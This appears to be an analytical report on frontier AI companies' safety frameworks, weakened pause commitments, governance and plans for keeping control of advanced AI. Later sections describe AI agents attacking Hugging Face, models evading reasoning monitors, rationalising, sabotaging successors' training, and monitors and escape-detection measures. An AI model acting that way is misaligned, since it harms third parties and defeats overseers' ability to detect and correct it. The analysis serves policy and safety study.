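A company that writes "may consider" or "as appropriate" hasn't committed to act, even if it intends to. The wording matters most at the last step, halting development. No company scored above 50% for its commitment to do so, and several have since weakened that commitment. Several also judge a model's danger by comparing it with what competitors already offer, so lower standards at one company can lead to lower standards at the others.

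Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside teams test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August, xAI had dropped the promise of outside testing and said only that "we may notify" the authorities.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Under version 2.0, a model's safety case, the argument that the model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. Under version 3.0, it "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 2.0 also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerously fast AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind was the only company in the study to cover all four main kinds of risk on SaferAI's list (weapons, cyberattacks,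 harmful manipulation and automated AI research), but it promises less about what it will do when it finds them.

Neither company gave clear reasons for the changes, so readers can't tell whether a company removed a number because it had learned the number was wrong or because it was weakening its commitment. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that these companies became less careful in practice. Publishing a list of changes with reasons would take very little work.

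### Who decides

Risk managers in other industries often separate three jobs. The people who run a business line are responsible for its risks, a risk department challenges them, and internal auditors check both. The separation is meant to keep someone who is paid to launch a product from being the only judge of whether it is safe.

AI companies' frameworks mostly lack these roles. Eight of the twelve scored zero on whether they have an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic scored well, for its Responsible Scaling Officer, though the study could not establish whether this person makes decisions or challenges them. Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the officer approves development and release decisions, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member, but the officer still has a lot of power over rules they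 must also follow.

Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. Outside audits are somewhat more common. G42 was the only company with a formal risk committee at management level, and only OpenAI and Naver had clear oversight by a board committee.

The next table shows who makes the final decision at the five frontier companies, based on the frameworks the Future of Life Institute examined in mid-2026.

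| Company | Who approves a release | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear in most cases |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk | The board has oversight, but its power over releases isn't stated |
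| xAI | Not stated | Nobody named |

OpenAI has the clearest arrangement. Its leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it, and a board committee can reverse their decision. The institute recommends taking that power away from the leaders, but somebody has to make the final decision, and no other company in the table describes a check as strong as the board committee. The committee's value depends on how much it learns before a release and how willing directors are to disagree with the chief executive, neither of which the framework can determine.

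At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive each risk report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The institute couldn't establish whether either body can veto the decision. However, both bodies must approve if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its model adds little to the danger that competitors already create. A veto is sensible in this case because a company under commercial pressure is especially likely to believe the excuse that others are doing it anyway.

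Google DeepMind's safety framework used to name three internal councils that could review the company's plans for responding to a dangerous model. Version 3.0 removed the names, and version 3.1 hasn't restored them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the people who approve a release are independent of the people who built the model.

### Changes since the study

SaferAI's scores for five leading companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI) stayed within two points between July 2025 and the study. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the July round, which also had 65 criteria. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in the first round, in October 2024, when SaferAI also considered system cards and research papers.

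The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators, but its own reviewers assign the grades. That month, they gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The order matches SaferAI's study, except that Meta and Google DeepMind, which were one point apart there, have swapped places. The grades look more favorable than SaferAI's scores of 34% or 20% because SaferAI measures companies against an ideal that no company has come close to.

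As of June 2026, OpenAI and xAI had not changed the frameworks that SaferAI scored, so the study's criticisms of them still apply. The other three frontier companies have published new versions of theirs.

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The policy now separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company's own commitments are less ambitious. In biology, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it commits itself to maintaining or improving its existing protections against known types of weapon. It also commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with outside review. Anthropic would probably score higher on reporting now and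 lower on stopping. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

Anthropic has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers cyberattacks and manipulation. The framework counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as large-scale harm, while the Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" only for much worse events, such as threats to human existence. Someone who read only one of the two would get the wrong idea of what Anthropic has promised.

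Meta's new version, from April 2026, names the executives responsible for risk, adds loss of control to the listed dangers and uses test scores to classify some cyber risks. But Meta discloses no test or score that would mark a model as dangerous for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It still recommends a security level for each serious threshold, on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. The recommended level is lower for a model that could help with biological weapons than for one that could automate AI research.

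The frameworks have become more detailed, but the main complaints have hardly changed. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that companies still lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. Seven months later it found that even the updated frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

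### How much the scores can tell

SaferAI scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, so a company would do well with a detailed document it ignored and badly with a short one, even if its internal practices were excellent. Microsoft got 50% for internal audit, the highest score in the study, because it says its framework falls under the company's normal internal audit. A company with equally good auditors would have scored zero if it hadn't mentioned them.

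The researchers also checked only whether a commitment exists, not its quality, so a company can earn credit for a clear threshold that it has set far too high. The weights and scores are also matters of judgement, but the researchers published their reasons for every score, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

Aviation and nuclear power may be the wrong benchmark for AI safety frameworks. Both industries had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, and their regulators can often estimate how likely a part is to fail. AI developers have no comparable record. Anthropic (2026) argues that risk governance in such a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". A precise promise made too early may turn out to be wrong, and the company then has to choose between following a bad rule and breaking its word. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary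 by AI governance researchers, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain written promises it won't follow.

This is a good defence of vague risk estimates, because the methods for better ones may not exist yet, but not of vague decision rights. A company doesn't need new science to appoint an internal auditor, say who can stop a release, or explain why it changed the wording of its framework. These are also the areas where SaferAI found the largest gap between what companies promise and what at least one of their peers already does.

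The case for flexibility was also stronger when companies used frameworks mainly to work out their own thinking. GovAI notes that the frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If a regulator can punish a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to write "may" instead of "will", so the law could encourage the vagueness it was meant to reduce.

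### Companies with no framework

Four of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded had no published safety framework in mid-2026: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai had promised one in an agreement at Seoul that Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

The three Chinese companies have signed a different set of commitments, drawn up by a research institute under China's industry ministry. Each company agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines", put a named leader in charge of AI safety and set up teams to assess risk. The commitments don't specify what a company should do when a model crosses a baseline, and one of the institute's reviewers dismissed commitments of this kind as "generic". Z.ai and Alibaba still got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

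## How promises to pause development changed

Keeping a pause commitment probably sets a company back more than keeping any other promise in a safety framework, because the company loses time to its rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each made such a commitment between 2023 and 2025, and each has since weakened it. Some of the commitments now depend on what competitors do.

| Company | Earlier promise | Promise in mid-2026 | Who decides | Role of competitors |
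|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its rivals have strong safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None before 2026, central now |
| OpenAI | From 2023: release nothing above "medium" risk | Release a High model only with sufficient safeguards; halt development of a Critical model without them | Company leadership, though a board committee can reverse the decision | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similar model without comparable safeguards |
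| Google DeepMind | From 2024: put development or release on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards aren't ready | Weaker, according to the Future of Life Institute | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Since 2025, Google's own adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them |
| Meta | From 2025: stop developing a model at its "critical" level if Meta can't reduce the risk | Weaker, according to the Future of Life Institute | Chief AI Officer | The 2025 version counted only dangers that Meta's model would uniquely enable |

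### Anthropic

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the policy as stating that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic can't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The quoted sentence makes no exception based on what other companies do.

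Anthropic left its promise to pause in place through 2024 and 2025 but loosened some of the rules that led up to a pause, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for the next safety level ahead of time, and in May it decided that its stricter security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders. Some of the reasons Anthropic gave for these changes are convincing. For example, testing every three months had pushed staff to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

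Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the general pause. Anthropic now promises to delay only "highly capable" models. Roughly, this means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that helps to double the pace of AI progress. Even then, the delay applies in just two situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
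- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a careless rival close behind, the situation most people have in mind when they worry about a race. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause in that case. A model that was very good at helping people make biological weapons but couldn't automate research wouldn't trigger a delay either, though Anthropic promises to keep up its existing protections against such weapons.

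The trigger has also been unclear. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If METR was comparing actual progress with what would have happened without AI, this near-doubling isn't enough on its own to show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

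### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI changed its promise earlier. Its 2023 framework allowed it to release only models rated "medium" risk or lower, while the 2025 version lets it release a model with High capabilities if the safeguards are good enough. This is a smaller change than the clear loosening Fortune (2025) described, because the 2023 rating measured the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with very good safeguards could already have qualified as medium. The more important change was a new clause about competitors. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

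The clause has conditions. OpenAI promises in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI therefore has to justify relaxing its rule, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic concedes that in many cases "we will not have enough information" to tell. When the evidence is poor, which seems likely between secretive companies, Anthropic may continue.

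OpenAI's promise about Critical models became relevant on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that less than two weeks later, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause is evidence that a developer will sometimes stop expensive work. It is less clear that the framework caused it, because OpenAI was also responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

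OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, as its models approached the framework's highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite could correct rules that OpenAI wrote before it understood the danger, or it could weaken them just as they begin to constrain the company. Readers can tell which by checking whether the old rules would have stopped a model that the new ones allowed.

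Google DeepMind and Meta have received less attention, though the Future of Life Institute urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". Google's original promise was already fairly weak, because the company could add other protections, such as more precise tests, instead of pausing development.

### Did the companies move the goalposts?

The institute's reviewers call these changes a "moving goalpost" that has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". As Axios pointed out, the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. But they aren't the only critics. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

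Anthropic's main defence is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

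The text supports the critics on the central point. Anthropic acknowledges that its previous policy applied regardless of what other developers did. It had competitors in 2023, so their existence can't be the new information that justified the change, though the strength of the competition might be. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals don't, "has not yet arisen".

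The new clause is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which all four companies promised to hold back a model that was too risky, with no exception for competition between developers. But the commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that it has complied with their wording.

The evidence is weak for the harsher charge that Anthropic changed the rule to avoid a pause that was about to start. The timing looks suspicious because, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. But under the old policy, crossing that threshold required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway.

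Anthropic's argument justifies some exception for careless rivals, but the company went further than it needed to by removing the default pause. It could have kept the default and let its board lift the pause after publishing evidence that a particular rival was about to release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this adds no commitment because any company is free to do so.

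### Why companies don't want to stop alone

Anthropic's argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race, and we score each outcome by how good it is for each of them.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

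If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

A promise to stop only if the other company stops can solve this, as long as each can check on the other. If each company always detects cheating immediately, neither can race alone for long, so the choice is between 3 and 1.

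Imperfect checks can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose that B catches A cheating with probability *p* and then races too. Cheating is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* to A on average, or 4 − 3*p*. When *p* is more than one third, this is less than the 3 A gets by keeping its promise. The checks must be better if A has more to gain from racing alone. If racing alone were worth 10, A would cheat unless the chance of detection was above seven ninths, or about 78%. A short lead could be worth a great deal once AI can speed up its own development, so a pause might need very good verification just when companies most want to break it.

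Now suppose the companies never agreed on how dangerous a model has to be before they stop, who decides whether it is that dangerous, or how to check that the other has stopped. Each company can say that its models aren't dangerous enough yet, or that it has seen no proof that the other has paused. Both then race and get 1 each without breaking their promises.

Anthropic's clause about careful rivals has some of these problems. It defines the trigger, at least roughly. But Anthropic judges both its own safeguards and everyone else's, and its rivals haven't agreed to show it anything.

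The example also assumes that racing while the other company pauses is attractive. If each company thought it would probably lose control of its own model, winning the race might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each would then prefer to pause if it expected the other to pause, and the companies would mainly need to convince each other that they saw the danger.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

By early June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objected that these calls would take effect only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and none of the proposals defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

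*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, was an attempt to address part of this problem. Its 1,171 signatories all worked at frontier AI companies and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, because these don't exist yet. In the example above, that means raising the chance of catching a cheat. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. The letter doesn't call for a slowdown or specify when anyone should use the tools, and it commits the companies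 to nothing in the meantime. But it makes it harder for any of them to claim that its rivals see no danger.

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but that even "an extra year or two" for safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

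Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, including any agreement to slow down. Anthropic promised to let these evaluators in regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

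The plan became more specific in November, with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei proposed a US law with requirements for risk assessment, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A government agency could make the wait much longer, and the evaluators could verify that companies complied. The law's effect would still depend heavily on how it defined "significantly more capable", since a company could avoid the wait by describing its new model as a minor improvement.

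Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days for now. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says this is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, less than three months. Waits of 60 to 90 days would instead add about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei says would help so much. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

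Häggström thinks that a company at risk of destroying the world should stop development even if its rivals don't. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that safe AI was impossible. Häggström doesn't accept that the race is worth winning, while Amodei thinks careful companies can win it safely.

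The 14-day wait is short, but it doesn't depend on competitors, unlike the delays in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also put off the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a better argument for a slowdown than most of the essays contain, although it's hard to tell from the number how serious the issues were.

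### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the November plan "regulatory capture" (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Regulatory capture is when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control, for instance because only large companies can afford to follow them. In September, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and argued that product liability should discipline AI companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

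The companies have something to gain. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that both were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look like cautious market leaders. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the story that talk of existential risk distracts from existing harms, such as the military use of AI.

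Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit the charge well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he says that states should remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that following the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also affect the leading companies most, because it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

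Sacks's alternative also has problems. A company that slows down alone gets the 0 in the payoff table. Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes because no company can pay for damage that far exceeds its own value. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but insufficient.

The danger of regulatory capture is greater in the details of the rules. A large developer can afford audits and embedded evaluators much more easily than a small one, and a company that helps define a dangerous model can choose a definition that suits its own products. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) accepts that AI needs regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress could adopt most of Amodei's plan and still meet this objection if people with no stake in the companies wrote the definitions and chose the evaluators.

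## Whether companies have plans for losing control of advanced AI

A slowdown would give companies more time to prepare, but they would still have to work out how to keep control of AI systems more capable than their own staff. A plan for this should specify a goal, a method for reaching it, and what evidence would show that the method is failing. It should also specify what the company would stop doing if that evidence appeared, and who has the power to order the stop.

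Suppose a company wants to prevent its models from copying themselves out of its data centres. It isolates the computers they run on and uses a second AI system to detect escape attempts. Every month, staff simulate escapes to measure how many the second system misses. If it misses more than one in a hundred, the head of security suspends all internal use of the model, and the chief executive can't reverse the decision. The threshold might be wrong and the isolation might fail, but this is a plan, and an outsider could check whether the company had followed it. A research programme usually has a goal and some methods to try, but no regular test, no threshold for failure, and no one with the authority to act when that threshold is crossed.

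### Grades for existential safety

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (July 2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including existential safety. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven reviewers then graded the companies against a written standard, each covering the domains they knew best and deciding how much weight to give each indicator. A company's grade in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall grade is the average of its six domain grades.

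The existential safety domain has four indicators: a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of the models it uses internally, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers.

| Company | Existential safety, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | C | C |
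| Meta | F | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded |

The institute's summary says that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, but its own table has nothing above a D+.

Anthropic's overall grade was a C+, but its grade for existential safety was a D+ (1.3 on the institute's scale). Its other grades were C+ (2.3) for risk assessment, B- (2.7) for both current harms and safety frameworks, B (3.0) for governance and B+ (3.3) for information sharing. These six values average 2.55. The published score is 2.66, probably because the letters round the underlying scores down. If Anthropic had scored zero for existential safety, the average would have been 2.33, which is still a C+. The overall grade is therefore almost no help in judging whether a company could keep control of its models.

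Even the D+ may overstate how good the companies' plans are. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The institute counted 46 relevant research publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta had nine, Alibaba four and the other four companies none. This research is valuable, but a company can publish a lot of it without deciding what to do if the research fails.

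The first edition, in November 2024, graded six companies. The July 2026 report compares only its overall grades with those in the previous edition. Of the eight companies graded in both reports, four got a lower overall grade and only Meta got a higher one. Some of the lower grades may be partly due to two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which have little to do with losing control of AI.

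The reviewers' main complaint about existential safety has hardly changed. In December 2025, they found that no company had a robust strategy for controlling AI that is smarter than people (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (Davies) describes the same finding as the lack of a testable plan. Seven months later, the reviewers still saw no credible plan, although the models had become much more capable and four companies had weakened their promises to pause.

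### What the methods should do

The leading companies rely heavily on three methods: alignment training, monitoring of a model's written reasoning, and interpretability.

Developers use alignment training to try to give a model the right goals and values. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means that the model tries to do the task it was given. Value alignment, which he considers more important in the long run, means that the model holds to good principles even when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new to it, and whether or not it thinks anyone is watching.

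Companies mostly train for alignment in two ways. In the first, another AI system compares the model's actions with a written set of principles and rewards actions that follow them. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of their training. The second way is to steer the model towards the better-behaved characters it has learned about from human writing. But if developers then train the model hard enough on difficult tasks, it can learn to rationalise, finding decent-sounding reasons for doing whatever completes the task.

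Since neither method is reliable, companies also need to check whether the training worked. Modern models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second AI system can read it for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI tries to reward models only for their results, not for how their reasoning looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything. But it told the Future of Life Institute that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models to a limited extent, though it found no clear evidence that this had made them harder to monitor.

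Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning at all.

Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a model rather than its written reasoning. It could in principle reveal that a model is lying even when everything it writes looks honest. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive set a goal of having tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team scaled back its ambitions, moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to partial methods that work well enough to be useful.

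### "Detection is not prevention"

One of the institute's reviewers objects to relying mainly on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". The reviewer also points out that detecting "most" problems leaves some undetected, and that studying a model's internals leaves out the setting where it operates. A model with a small flaw may be harmless in a chat window but dangerous if it has access to a company's servers.

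The objection is right about some failures but too strong for others. Suppose a monitor notices 10% of a model's harmful actions. If the model needs only one action to do irreversible damage, it has a 90% chance of succeeding unnoticed. If it needs 20 actions, and the company stops it after the first one the monitor notices, that chance falls to about 12% (0.9^20). Even a poor monitor can therefore prevent a failure that takes many actions, as long as someone acts on the alarm. However, the 12% figure assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of noticing each action, which would not hold if the model found a blind spot and used it every time.

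OpenAI now has a rule for responding to serious alerts about its models. Before the Hugging Face attack, it didn't monitor every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which detectors inside the model check every fragment of text it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

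An hour is a long time for AI agents that can attack another company's computers. But the default is sensible, because staff don't have to prove that the danger is real before they stop. OpenAI also devotes extra computing power to monitoring, roughly 20% of what the monitored work needs.

Another reviewer criticises the use of alignment as a main strategy, because some of the worst harms so far, such as suicides and cyberattacks, arguably come from models that go along with their users too readily. This is a good argument against relying on goal alignment alone, but it doesn't apply to value alignment, since a model with good values would refuse to help with a cyberattack.

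### Google DeepMind's strategy

Google DeepMind's most detailed strategy document is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 technical report by its safety team. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the report concerns AI that performs about as well as the top 1% of skilled adults. It names four sources of severe harm: misuse, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on the first two.

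The report proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers would train the model well and surround it with enough security that it can't do much damage even if the training failed. Before using a model, the developer would have to argue either that it isn't capable of causing severe harm or that the safeguards would catch it if it tried. The first argument gets weaker with every generation of models, so developers have to rely increasingly on the second.

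This is a good way to organise the problem, and it is especially sensible to plan for the first line of defence to fail. But the report sets out a research agenda. The company's policy is its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind (2025) expanded to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The April 2026 version adds an early-warning level for stealth and situational awareness (for instance, a model's understanding that it is being tested). If Google DeepMind judges that using such a model internally poses an unacceptable risk, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

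Google DeepMind promised a hold in the 2024 version of its framework. In the next version, it said only that its response "may involve" one, and the institute found no such commitment in the two versions after that.

### OpenAI's strategy

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company aims to have this researcher by March 2028 but admits it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that fully improves itself and stays aligned.

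OpenAI's answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI, which Kahn considers circular. It isn't quite circular, because people might be able to check a model that is only slightly more capable than they are, use it to help check the next one, and continue from there. But each step has to be very reliable. If each step had a 2% chance of missing a serious problem, the chance of missing at least one over ten steps would be about 18%. After a miss, checks on every later model would depend on help from one that people shouldn't have trusted.

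OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, also describes what losing control might look like. It sorts models into three tiers. A tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

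These descriptions are more concrete than most, but OpenAI attaches no particular safeguard to any of the tiers and calls them "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself. It has only a general rule against deploying a model when the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. At tier 3, OpenAI would also have lost much of its ability to measure that risk. The framework doesn't specify what OpenAI will rely on once monitoring stops working, which a plan for tier 3 would have to include.

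OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter, since it can require OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model. It also lists ways to oversee a model that might be misaligned, such as human approval of its actions and logs that nobody can edit, but only as examples. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch calls the 2025 version "clearly better" than the previous one but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". One of its complaints is that OpenAI generally doesn't say how sure it has to be that a safeguard works.

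### Anthropic's strategy

Anthropic comes closest to a plan with dates. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for models that could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For instance, a model used heavily inside Anthropic might tamper with its successor's training or with evidence about its own safety. Anthropic commits to reporting on such models' abilities and inclinations, how it monitors them, and how much risk they pose. It recommends further measures for the whole industry, including strict limits on what AI systems can access inside a company. Anthropic expects to meet this industry standard but doesn't guarantee it.

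Anthropic's main safeguard for AI that can automate research is what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of sabotage by people or models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a target date of 1 January 2027 for this and 1 July 2027 for a broad strengthening of internal security. Anthropic also thought that AI capable of fully automating the work of top research teams might arrive as soon as early 2027. If it does, the records would be ready just in time, but the security work would be about half a year late.

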